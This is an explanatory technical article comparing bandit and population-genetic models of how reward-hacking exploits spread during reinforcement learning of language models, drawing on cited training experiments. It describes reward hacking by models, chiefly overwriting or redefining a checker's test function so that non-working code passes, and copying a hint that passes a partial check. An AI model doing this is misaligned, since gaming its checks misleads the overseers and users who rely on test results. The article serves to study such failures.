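# Where bandit and population-genetic models of reward hacking in language-model training break down

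## How the two models describe an exploit taking over a training run

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning system earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. An exploit is a particular way of doing this. Language models can pick up exploits during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces outputs, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An exploit may stay rare for many training steps (updates of the model's parameters) and then, within comparatively few steps, appear in most of the model's outputs.

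Two simple models account for that pattern. One comes from bandit theory, which studies repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. The other comes from population genetics and describes how a rare mutant with a reproductive advantage displaces the resident type. Both models reduce a network with billions of parameters to a single number, the share of outputs that show the exploit, and they are more alike than their different terms suggest.

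### One step of training

In a coding task, the prompt describes a programming problem, the model writes a program, and a checker runs the program against some tests. The checker might load its tests into a function, then execute the model's program in the same session, then call the function. A program that happens to define a function with the same name replaces the tests. If the new function is empty, it raises no error, and the checker records a pass.

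The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes test rewriting as environment-level exploitation because it alters the scoring system. It puts the much milder practice of padding an answer for a judge that likes long answers in a different class. It defines reward hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that maximize the reward used in training while degrading the true objective that reward stands in for. The score used in training is the proxy reward. The gold reward is a stricter score that stands for the intended task, such as a second set of tests that the program cannot touch. Overwriting a test earns full proxy reward whether or not the program solves anything.

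A rollout is one complete output that the training algorithm samples from the model and scores. A policy-gradient method samples a batch of rollouts and compares each score with a baseline, typically an average. For every rollout it computes the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that rollout more probable. It moves them that way if the rollout beat the baseline and the opposite way if it fell short. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) the general rule comes to this:

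change in θ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is the prompt, y is the rollout, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y given x. A is the advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus the baseline. Subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction. The formula includes the program's score but not how the program got it, so it treats a program that passes by solving the problem the same as one that passes by erasing the tests.

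Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. It is the algorithm with which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the settings: 16 outputs for each question and 32 questions per step, so 512 rollouts behind every update. For competition code, the reward came from running the program on predefined test cases. Within each group of 16, the advantage of rollout i is

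A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one program in a group of 16 passes and earns 1 while the other fifteen earn 0, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The passing program then has an advantage of about +3.9, and each failing one about −0.26. If eight had passed, each passing program would have an advantage of +1 and each failing one −1. Training therefore strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard problem, and if that program passed by overwriting the tests, training reinforces the overwriting. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when every rollout in a group passes, or none does, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

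GRPO also has a cap on how much changing a rollout's probability can improve the training objective, and a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The simple models leave out both. Leaving out the cap makes little difference. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rate or Fate?* that it affects only second-order terms when steps are small.

### The bandit with two arms

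A bandit problem has a fixed set of options, called arms, each with its own expected reward. A language model chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, thousands of times per answer, but the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete, and many implementations treat the whole completion as a single action. The thousands of different texts that a model might write in answer to one prompt mostly fall into a few recurring approaches to the problem, which Rad and colleagues call reasoning modes. A mode's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its texts. Rad and colleagues simplify the model further by treating these modes as the arms, so that each prompt becomes a small bandit problem.

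For an exploit, two arms will do. The honest arm covers every program that attempts the problem, well or badly, and the exploit arm every program that replaces the tests. Write p for the probability of the exploit arm. The standard set-up, which Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, lay out formally, gives each arm an adjustable number, θ_E for the exploit and θ_H for honest work, and turns the numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

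p = exp(θ_E) / (exp(θ_E) + exp(θ_H))

Only the difference θ_E − θ_H matters, and it equals ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the exploit's odds. Machine-learning papers also call θ_E and θ_H themselves logits, but from here on, "the exploit's logit" means the difference.

In an invented example, programs that overwrite the tests always pass, and honest programs pass 40% of the time. The reward gap, meaning the exploit's expected reward minus that of honest work, is then 0.6. Before reinforcement learning begins, one rollout in a thousand shows the exploit, so the initial frequency p0 is 0.001.

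Gradient ascent changes an arm's number in proportion to the arm's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward; this is the expression in Lu and colleagues. With two arms the average is the honest reward plus p times the gap, and the algebra collapses:

push on θ_E = p(1 − p) × reward gap

push on θ_H = −p(1 − p) × reward gap

The two numbers move in opposite directions at the same speed. The push on each is about 0.0006 at the start of the example and 0.15, roughly 250 times larger, by the time half of all rollouts show the exploit. The early push is small because only one rollout in a thousand shows the exploit, even though the exploit's advantage over the average is then at its largest, almost the full 0.6.

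*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of model with any number of arms. It treats a language model as a mixture of fixed policies with softmax weights, so training changes which policy is expressed but not the policies themselves. The paper proves that under continuous gradient ascent, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one goes to zero. With two arms and a positive reward gap, the exploit's share therefore goes to one from any starting point above zero. Rad and colleagues stress that a mode with no initial probability stays at none, since the algorithm can only reinforce what the model sometimes produces. In the bandit model, then, the outcome is fixed in advance for any exploit that the language model can produce, and only the timing is open.

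### The same run as natural selection

The second model replaces the policy with a population in which each rollout corresponds to one individual. Each individual belongs to a type, and the type with the higher fitness leaves more descendants, so its frequency rises. The correspondence is fairly literal, because a policy over a few behaviours and the make-up of a population are both lists of shares that sum to one. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) observes that drawing an individual at random from the population is equivalent to sampling an action from the policy.

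The replicator equation describes how the shares change:

dp_i/dt = p_i × (f_i − f̄)

The share of type i is p_i, its fitness is f_i, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. A type fitter than the average grows, a less fit one shrinks, and the rate of growth relative to the type's present size is exactly the distance from the average. The average moves as the fitter type spreads, so a type that was well ahead of a poor population has no edge left once it makes up the whole of it. With two types the equation reduces to

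dp/dt = s × p(1 − p)

where s is the fitness difference between exploit and honest work. The factor p is there because existing copies do the reproducing, and the factor 1 − p because a type can only spread at the expense of the others.

| Population genetics | Training run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of a type | Share of rollouts that show the behaviour |
| Fitness | Expected reward |
| Selection coefficient (s) | Reward gap, multiplied by the learning rate |
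| Genetic drift | Sampling noise from a finite number of rollouts |
| Establishment of a mutant | First reinforced exploit |

The third row includes the learning rate because a selection coefficient measures speed. The learning rate sets how far one step moves the parameters, and so converts a reward score into a speed. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the effective gap also depends on how varied the rewards currently are.

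In genetics, drift is change in frequency by chance alone, and it matters most in small populations. Rad and colleagues find its counterpart in the finite size of the GRPO group. Each update depends on which rollouts are sampled, so the run deviates randomly from the smooth curve by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the group size. This noise has the same mathematical form as in the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift. When an exploit is rare, the noise largely determines what happens to it. If one rollout in a thousand uses the exploit, a group of 16 contains an exploit about 1.6% of the time, and a full step of 512 rollouts contains at least one about 40% of the time, assuming the exploit is equally likely on all 32 problems. A group without an exploit leaves the two-arm bandit unchanged, because every rollout pulled the honest arm and the advantages sum to zero,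 so the updates cancel.

The last row of the table is the loosest match. A favourable mutation starts as a single copy and often dies out by chance. Geneticists call it established once it has enough copies for selection to outweigh chance. The nearest event in training is the first update that contains an exploit with a positive advantage and so raises its probability. But a lost mutant is gone until the mutation happens again, whereas a softmax never reduces a probability to zero, so an exploit that missed one batch may well turn up in the next. Mutation has no row because neither simple model includes it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) suggests a possible counterpart in training: an entropy term in the update, which pushes the model to keep its outputs varied.

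The same work reads the replicator equation as the limit of a policy update when the step size shrinks to nothing, and one of its tables pairs softmax policy gradient with multiplicative weights, a rule that multiplies each option's share by a factor growing with its payoff. For plain gradient ascent that pairing is too loose. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the policy gradient as share times distance from the average payoff, which does look like the replicator equation. The trouble is on the left-hand side. The gradient gives the speed of the arm's adjustable number, while the replicator equation gives the speed of its share, and converting one into the other brings in p(1 − p) a second time:

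replicator equation: dp/dt = s × p(1 − p)

softmax bandit, plain gradient: dp/dt = 2 × learning rate × reward gap × [p(1 − p)]²

Rad and colleagues arrive at the same squared term for GRPO, except that the gap is divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Rarity slows the growth of a mutant in one way and of a softmax arm in two. Few rollouts contain the exploit, so its logit gets only a small push, and a push of a given size changes a small share only a little.

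The two models coincide exactly if the bandit is updated with the natural gradient instead, which measures the size of a step by how much the output distribution changes. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes and colleagues (2019) get the replicator equation by changing one line of policy gradient so that it skips differentiating through the softmax. With ordinary policy gradient, the exploit still wins in both models when the reward gap is positive, but the predicted takeover times differ, by a lot when p0 is small.

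### The argument and its six premises

While the exploit is rare, few rollouts contain it, so each update raises its share only slightly. But each increase puts more exploits into the next batch, which makes the next update larger. For most of the run, this compounding happens at levels too low to notice on a plot. Once the share reaches a few per cent, the same process carries it past half in a fraction of the time already elapsed. Growth slows only when few rollouts without the exploit remain. The visible jump is the late part of a process that began with the first reinforced exploit, and it doesn't require the model to gain a new ability or the engineers to change a setting.

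This follows from the equations, but whether it also holds when training an actual language model depends on six premises. The growth curves come next, followed by a test of each premise in the order listed below.

1. The exploit has a fixed reward advantage over honest work. In the example the gap has to stay at 0.6 from the first step to the last, with honest programs passing 40% of the time throughout. The sign of the gap decides whether the exploit spreads at all, and its size sets the pace.

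2. The exploit is a single arm. An empty test function, a test function that always returns success and a program that deletes the tests share one probability and one logit. Reinforcing any of them reinforces all of them equally, and a single number, p0, describes how common they were at the outset.

3. Each prompt learns by itself. An update computed on a sorting problem leaves the probability of overwriting the tests on a graph problem where it was. The exploit then has to be discovered and reinforced separately on every prompt, and the curve for the whole run is an average over many private takeovers, each with its own starting time.

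4. An output either is the exploit, paid in full, or is not. A program that tries to replace the test function and misspells its name counts as honest work and earns whatever its solution earns. No reward leads part of the way to the exploit, so training cannot favour it until the model has produced a complete one by chance.

5. The reward function stays the same. Nobody repairs the checker halfway through the run or adds a penalty for touching the tests. In the language of the population model, the environment is constant, and the type that is fitter today is fitter tomorrow.

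6. The measured hacking rate is the frequency of that arm. Researchers do not observe p. They plot the output of some detector, or the distance between proxy and gold reward, and read the curve as if it were p. The other five premises concern the behaviour of the model under training; this one ties that behaviour to the plot, and without it a sudden jump on the plot need not be a sudden jump in what the model does.

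## What the models predict about delay and suddenness

The delay of an exploit, written t50, is the number of training steps until half of all rollouts show it. The rise time is the number of steps in which its share of rollouts goes from 10% to 90%. Rise time divided by delay measures suddenness, and a smaller ratio means a more sudden takeover. The ratio does not depend on the learning rate, because doubling the learning rate halves both numbers.

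In both the replicator equation and the softmax bandit, the rate at which an exploit spreads depends on p(1 − p), where p is the exploit's share of rollouts, but the two models raise this term to different powers. For an exploit that starts at one rollout in ten thousand, this changes the predicted ratio of delay to rise time by a factor of about 180.

### Three growth laws

The algebra is easiest using the logit of the exploit's share p, ln(p/(1 − p)), which starts far below zero for a rare exploit and reaches zero when p is one half. The share changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of the logit, so the growth laws differ only in how fast training changes the logit.

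In the replicator equation the push is a constant, s. The logit climbs in a straight line, so the delay is its initial distance from zero divided by its speed:

dp/dt = s × p(1 − p)

t50 = ln((1 − p0)/p0) / s ≈ ln(1/p0) / s

Making the exploit ten times rarer adds 2.3/s steps to the delay, however rare it was before.

Under plain softmax policy gradient, the push on the logit is itself proportional to p(1 − p). Let c stand for the constants (the reward gap, the learning rate and a factor of 2). Integrating from p0 to one half gives

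dp/dt = c × [p(1 − p)]²

t50 = (1/c) × [(1 − 2p0)/(p0(1 − p0)) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)] ≈ 1/(c × p0)

Now an exploit that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long.

GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that the exploit always earns 1 and honest work always earns 0. The standard deviation in a large group is then √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the plain push by it leaves √(p(1 − p)):

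dp/dt = c × [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

t50 = 2(1 − 2p0) / (c × √(p0(1 − p0))) ≈ 2/(c × √p0)

Rad and colleagues derive and solve this equation for the decline of wrong answers under a perfect checker. Here it describes the growth of the exploit instead. A tenfold drop in p0 multiplies the delay by about 3.2.

So the laws differ in how far they correct for rarity. Plain policy gradient makes no correction. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels half of the handicap on a logarithmic scale. Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), would cancel all of it and give back the replicator equation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the same difference by what training maximizes, which is the success rate p without division by the standard deviation and 2 arcsin(√p) with it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*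 (2025) arrives at nearly the same arcsine function. At p = 0.0001, the arcsine function has a slope of 100, compared with 1 for p itself, so a small gain in a rare behaviour counts for far more.

Simulations show the effect. Bay and Yearick trained 6,000 independent one-parameter "prompts" for 150 steps with 8 rollouts each. The quarter with the lowest starting success rates reached an average of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Hennes and colleagues compared plain softmax gradient with a multiplicative-weights rule in a coin-matching game whose opponent changes sides partway through. The plain gradient adapted more slowly because the better action after the switch had become rare.

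The power also decides how sudden the takeover looks. These are the exact ratios, not the small-p0 approximations:

| Growth law | Delay for small p0 | Rise time ÷ delay at p0 = 0.01 | Rise time ÷ delay at p0 = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | ln(1/p0)/s | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2/(c√p0) | 0.54 | 0.053 |
| Plain softmax gradient | 1/(c × p0) | 0.25 | 0.0027 |

The rise time is measured between two fixed shares, so it does not depend on p0. A lower p0 makes a takeover more sudden only by lengthening the wait. If the wait at p0 = 0.0001 is 1,000 steps, the rise takes about 480 steps under the replicator equation, 53 under the GRPO law and 3 under plain gradient. To match the GRPO law's ratio of rise time to wait, 0.053, the replicator equation would need a p0 of around 10^−36. So the population model, in its textbook form, explains why an exploit takes over but not why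 the takeover should look abrupt.

### Groups of ordinary size

The 3/2 power rests on two conditions that a real run may not meet.

One assumption is that only the exploit makes rewards differ within a group. In the running example, honest programs pass 40% of the time, so rewards vary even when no rollout contains the exploit, and their standard deviation starts at about 0.49. That number barely moves while the exploit is rare, so dividing by it changes the constant and leaves the power at 2. The square-root delay therefore applies to problems that honest programs almost never solve. Rad and colleagues find the same dependence on reward variance at the other end of the curve, where the last wrong answers fade as 1/t² if the variance vanishes with them and as 1/t if it doesn't.

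The other condition is that groups are large enough to contain the exploit. Bay and Yearick work out the GRPO update for a group of any size G. If k of its rollouts succeed, the push on the logit is exactly √(k(G − k))/G, and it is zero when all succeed or all fail. For an exploit much rarer than 1/G, nearly every group contains none. The chance of such a silent group is about 1 − Gp, an approximation also given in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which reports that 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training. Most of the remaining groups contain a single exploit, so the average push is

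(G × p) × √(G − 1)/G = p × √(G − 1)

This is proportional to p, rather than to √p as in the large-group law. The delay is again proportional to 1/p0, but shorter by a factor of √(G − 1).

For groups of 16 and p0 = 0.0001, the true average push is about 0.0004, while the large-group formula gives 0.01. Integrating the exact expression gives a delay of roughly 2,600/c instead of 200/c, and a suddenness of 0.0044 instead of 0.053. The square-root law begins to apply only when the exploit's share nears 1/16, or about 6%, and by then anyone who reads the outputs can see the exploit. For exploits rare enough to make the delay interesting, GRPO with ordinary group sizes behaves like plain policy gradient with a larger constant.

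Under GRPO, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt should about halve the delay before a rare exploit takes over on a problem that honest work cannot solve. Under plain policy gradient, the expected delay would not change, because a larger group finds more exploits but each counts for less in the average. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on LeetCode programming problems with GRPO and found that more rollouts per prompt can make the exploit take over sooner. They attribute this to the greater chance of discovering the exploit. GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains why averaging does not cancel that advantage.

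A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards silent groups and samples new ones until it has enough mixed groups. On a problem that honest work never solves, every group it keeps contains an exploit, usually just one, so the push stays at √(G − 1)/G however rare the exploit is. This constant push brings back the replicator equation, and the delay in steps grows only with ln(1/p0), although each early step needs an enormous number of rollouts. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO was the fastest of the three methods and sampled 3.5 times as much. Engineers adopt this kind of resampling to avoid wasted updates, but on problems that honest work never solves, it also removes most of the protection that came from the exploit being rare.

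These formulas all describe average updates, but a rare exploit gets no reinforcement for many steps and then a large update. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when a group contains a single success, the success side of the update depends on one rollout, with no averaging to reduce the noise. The exploit can therefore take over at quite different times in two runs with identical settings. Deng and colleagues saw this in their repeated runs, so they predict a distribution of delays for each training recipe instead of a single number.

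All three laws, with or without the correction for group size, imply that a rarer exploit takes over later. They differ on whether a tenfold drop in frequency adds a fixed number of steps to the wait, triples it or multiplies it by ten. The shared prediction holds only when everything else is equal. Across 325 runs with two sizes of the Qwen3 model, Deng and colleagues found cases in which the model with the higher initial hacking rate took substantially longer to reach half. These cases don't refute the laws, because two starting models can also differ in how well they solve the problems honestly, and so in the reward gap, but they do show that p0 alone isn't enough to rank training runs by risk.

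### When the checker makes mistakes

The constant c was positive throughout, and its sign matters more than the power. Rad and colleagues study the sign by letting a checker err at random. It passes a correct program with one probability, the true positive rate, and an incorrect program with another, the false positive rate. The difference between the two is Youden's index, J, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin flip. For p, the share of incorrect answers, they obtain

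dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. (With one adjustable number per prompt in place of two, the factor of 2 disappears.) Incorrect answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At J = 0 the average push vanishes and only sampling noise moves the share.

If we treat honest work as the correct answer and the exploit as the incorrect one, J is the reward gap with its sign reversed. In the running example, J is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. When an exploit earns more reward than honest work, the checker is worse than useless on that pair of behaviours, even if it judges ordinary programs well.

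The experiment used Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, and 10,239 Python problems. Rad and colleagues set J by flipping the checker's verdicts at random, then trained the model with GRPO for 1,410 steps, with groups of 8 and five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems at the first attempt. Training with a perfect checker raised that to 20.8%. With J at 0.7 it reached 18.6%, and with J at 0.3 either 14.6% or 16.0%, depending on which kind of error dominated. At J = 0 it ended at 13.4%, close to where it began, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%.

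The clear change of direction at zero is good evidence that the sign of the reward difference decides which behaviour spreads. The size of the collapse is harder to interpret because, as Rad and colleagues point out, answers cut off for length automatically scored zero, which may have pushed the effective J below −0.1. They also claim that noise changes only the speed of learning, not the final outcome ("rate, not fate"), but acknowledge that the runs stopped too early to test this. The experiment also does not test the delay. A model cannot learn to trigger a random flip, so there was no rare exploit to discover and no initial frequency to vary.

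The delay formulas all go to infinity as p0 goes to zero, which is consistent with Rad and colleagues' claim that a behaviour of zero probability can never grow. But a softmax never assigns exactly zero probability, so for an exploit the length of the run matters more than whether p0 is zero. At 512 rollouts per step, an exploit with a probability of one in ten million first appears after about 20,000 steps on average. Most runs would end before then, unless updates on other prompts raised the exploit's probability, and a model with a separate bandit for each prompt excludes that possibility.

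The penalty for moving away from the reference model, which the simple models leave out, can also prevent an exploit from taking over rather than just delay it. Rad and colleagues add the penalty to their equation as a pull on the logit that strengthens with distance from its starting value. Suppose σ is constant and the strength of the pull is one hundredth of the constant in front of [p(1 − p)]². An exploit that starts at 10% then climbs to about 95% before the two forces balance. One that starts at 0.01% gets so small a push that the pull stops it at about 0.0101%. Rad and colleagues state that each setting has a single resting point, but their equation can have two stable ones when the exploit is rare and the penalty is weak. A run that starts with the exploit at a very low share settles at the lower one.

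### A nearly ideal test

Few experiments vary the initial frequency while holding everything else fixed. The AI company Prime Intellect came close in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Its researchers planted an exploit by rewarding Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, for using a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. The reward was a weighted sum of a visible part for following the instructions and a hidden part for using the word. The runs lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

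In the experiment on rarity, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, without the formatting rules whose difficulty Prime Intellect varied in other runs. Six hidden words were tested, one at a time. This set-up meets most of the premises almost by construction. There is only one prompt, so nothing depends on transfer between prompts. A story either contains the word or doesn't, so there are no partial exploits, and the detector makes no mistakes. The reward rule stays the same, and with no formatting task competing with the word, the reward gap should stay roughly constant too.

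One word, "whisper", was in 84% of the stories before training, so it had no delay to measure. Among the others, rarer words took longer. The last three columns below give each growth law's predictions. Each law has one constant, fitted by least squares to the four words that reached half within the run.

| Hidden word | Initial frequency | Steps to half | Logarithmic law (replicator) | Square-root law (GRPO, large groups) | Reciprocal law (plain gradient) |
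|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 29 | 21 | 11 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 38 | 39 | 35 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 40 | 48 | 53 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 45 | 67 | 101 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100, so its true delay was probably only a little more than that.

The logarithmic law is least accurate for rare words, which are the cases that matter. Prime Intellect describes the relation as log-linear above a frequency of about 1%, but only "forgotten" and "midnight" lie in that range with a delay to measure, and a line can always be drawn through two points. Extended to the rarer words, the line predicts 23 steps for "ocean", 25 for "copper" and 28 for "tuesday", but the actual delays were roughly two to four times as long. The square-root law comes within five steps of the actual delay for each of the four words used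 for fitting, but its prediction for "tuesday" is much too short. The reciprocal law is right for "tuesday" but predicts 3 steps for "forgotten", which took 11.

GRPO with finite groups would produce a square-root law for common words that changes to a reciprocal law for rare ones. If the batch size counts rollouts, no group can be larger than 128, and the three rarest words all start below 1/128. The data in the table are too weak to confirm this explanation, though they seem consistent with it.

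The initial frequencies are uncertain. All six are consistent with counts from a sample of 640 stories, and the three lowest correspond to 3, 2 and 1 stories. One occurrence in 640 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.004% to 0.87% for the true frequency, so "Tuesday" may have been more common than "ocean". If its frequency was 0.07%, less than half the measured value, the square-root law fits it well. The logarithmic law is harder to reconcile with the data, because with the constant used in the table it would need a frequency below one in a million. Each delay also comes from a run whose early course depended on when the word first appeared, so repeated runs might have given quite different delays.

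The results therefore support "rarer means later" and count against a purely logarithmic delay, but they don't distinguish between the other two laws. They give less support to Prime Intellect's broader conclusion that there is no rarity floor for exploits, because the rarest word it tried probably appeared within the first few steps. In the same set-up, a one-in-a-million word would take nearly 8,000 steps on average to appear once, and these runs lasted 100 steps.

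## When the exploit pays no more than honest work

The running example has a fixed gap of 0.6 because it treats all honest programs as one arm with an average reward of 0.4. Each individual program gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so a program that solves the problem gets the same reward as one that erases the tests. Policy gradient reinforces every passing program, honest or not. Training can therefore make the exploit more common while also raising the honest pass rate, and a higher honest pass rate narrows the gap.

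### Three arms instead of two

Suppose we split the honest arm. Let h be the share of rollouts that pass by solving the problem, x the share that pass by the exploit, and f the share that fail. The average reward is then h + x = 1 − f, so the reward for every passing rollout is f above the average.

The replicator equation then becomes

dh/dt = s × h × f

dx/dt = s × x × f

Honest successes and exploits grow at the same relative rate, so the ratio of exploits to honest successes, x/h, never changes. Each takes over part of the failures' share in proportion to its own starting share.

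Under plain softmax policy gradient, the push on each arm's adjustable number also depends on how common the arm is. It is h × f for honest success and x × f for the exploit (times the learning rate), and the logarithm of x/h is the difference between the two numbers. Therefore

d ln(x/h)/dt = learning rate × (x − h) × f

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the same equation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the score). The more common of the two passing behaviours increases its lead over the rarer one, and the larger the lead, the faster it grows.

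If honest success starts at 0.30 and the exploit at 0.01, the right-hand side is −0.20 times the learning rate, so the exploit declines relative to honest success. If honest success starts at only 0.001, the right-hand side is +0.009 times the learning rate and the exploit gains, slowly at first because so few rollouts pass. The table gives the exploit's eventual share of rollouts.

| Starting shares | Two arms, fixed gap | Three arms, replicator | Three arms, softmax gradient |
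|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.30, x = 0.01 | 100% | 3.2% | 0% |
| h = 0.001, x = 0.01 | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| h = 0.40, x = 0.001 | 100% | 0.25% | 0% |

The last row is the running example. The two-arm model predicts that the exploit is certain to take over. In the three-arm softmax model, the exploit barely rises above its initial 0.1% before it declines, because honest skill can improve. When the exploit and honest work earn equal reward, the exploit takes over only where honest success is rarer than the exploit.

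The exploit's share of rollouts can rise for a while even in a run that honest successes come to dominate. In the first row, under softmax, it climbs from 1% to about 1.1% as passing rollouts of both kinds replace failures. It starts to fall when honest successes make up about half of all rollouts, and it is below 0.5% by the time they make up 95%. Under the replicator equation, the exploit's share triples and then stops rising. A rising hacking rate early in training is therefore weak evidence that the exploit will take over, and the ratio of exploits to honest successes is a better number to watch.

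GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how quickly exploits or honest solutions come to dominate, but not which is expected to, because both receive the same advantage when they succeed in the same group. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, which studies the loss of variety among correct solutions, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that under GRPO the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers favours the more common one. Their proof counts any answer the checker accepts as correct, so it also covers exploits. They also trained a toy softmax policy with three accepted outputs. Probability concentrated on the output that started out most likely, or on an arbitrary one when all three started equal. On a problem where honest solutions and exploits are both very rare, which one comes to dominate may depend on which is sampled first.

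As the model gets better at solving tasks honestly, each exploit is also reinforced less. In a GRPO group of 16, an exploit's advantage is +3.9 if the other fifteen programs fail, +0.26 if fourteen of them pass honestly, and zero if all fifteen do. Lochab and colleagues show that once every output passes, the reward gradient vanishes for any mixture of accepted outputs. A run that reaches a 100% pass rate with exploits in 3% of its rollouts therefore keeps them.

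### When the rarer behaviour wins anyway

The rule that the more common behaviour wins assumes one adjustable number per arm, and the result depends on what counts as an arm. Rad and colleagues find that among equally rewarded arms, GRPO converges on the one with the highest initial probability. If honest success at 0.30 consists of fifty unrelated solutions at 0.006 each, GRPO converges on an exploit at 0.01, even though honest success as a whole is thirty times as common. In a real network, different solutions share parameters, so reinforcing one also helps others to some degree, and honest success behaves like something between one arm and fifty.

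Moya and colleagues give a general condition for networks with shared parameters. The exploit gains on honest success when the sum of two terms is positive. The first, which they call leakage, measures whether the direction in parameter space that favours correct answers over failures also favours exploits over correct answers. The second is q, the exploit's share of passing outputs, times the squared distance between the average gradients of the two behaviours, so it is never negative and grows with q. In the three-arm bandit, the leakage is −1 and the second term is 2q, so the exploit gains when q is above one half, but shared parameters can move this threshold.

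In Moya and colleagues' experiment with a log-linear bandit, in which actions share a fixed set of features, the exploit didn't need an initial majority to grow, though the initial balance still mattered. When q started at 0.3, the exploit's share rose throughout, although it should have fallen under the three-arm rule, and correctness improved before declining. When q started at 0.1, correctness improved along with the reward. When q started at 0.5, correctness fell from the beginning.

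Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment had a more lopsided result. The task was to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the exploit was to copy the hint, which gave a wrong answer that passed. They first fine-tuned the very small Qwen2-0.5B on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% failures, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. After training, 99.4% of answers to test prompts passed the check, but 2.2% were correct.

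Under the three-arm rule, chance decides the outcome when the start is even. Copying probably won so clearly because it is the same operation on every prompt, while the correct replacement depends on the digits. The start may also have been uneven, because a model this small may learn to copy from its demonstrations more reliably than it learns to compute. In either case, counting exploits and honest successes before training would have given little warning.

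### Making honest success scarce

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used GRPO to train Microsoft's 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and a further 3 for passing all the tests, and the models were allowed to rewrite the function that ran those tests. A working exploit and a correct solution therefore both earned 3.5. On medium and hard problems, both models first made failed attempts to rewrite the tests, then temporarily returned to honest solving, and eventually settled on rewriting the tests.

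In one intervention, Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never switched to the exploit. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still switched to it.

That fits the three-arm model, but tests of already trained models suggest that difficulty may also raise the exploit's initial frequency, as well as affecting the supply of honest successes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard tasks, but used one in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on variants that took about twice as many steps to complete honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the difficulty of Wordle and two other puzzles over five levels and found that hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games. An easier problem set may therefore help honest work by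 both raising h and lowering x.

Wu and Tang's other intervention avoids this confusion. They kept the easier problems fixed and limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, with caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of 256 programs per step. Both models switched to successful test rewriting sooner when the cap was lower. Since the cap changes neither the problems nor the exploit, this is the best available evidence that honest successes hold an exploit back by competing with it. It doesn't settle which growth law is right, because under the replicator equation too, a cap lowers the growth rate of honest success relative to an exploit with the same reward, which shifts the ratio towards the exploit.

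The three-arm model also does not fully explain the final results. After training on the medium and hard problems with write access, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 99.9% of its attempts at held-out problems. When Wu and Tang took write access away, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole. If each problem were a separate three-arm bandit, training should have produced honest solutions on the problems where solving began ahead of the exploit, and exploits on the rest. Instead, the exploit also displaced honest work on problems the model could have learned to solve, so changes in behaviour must have carried over from one problem to another.

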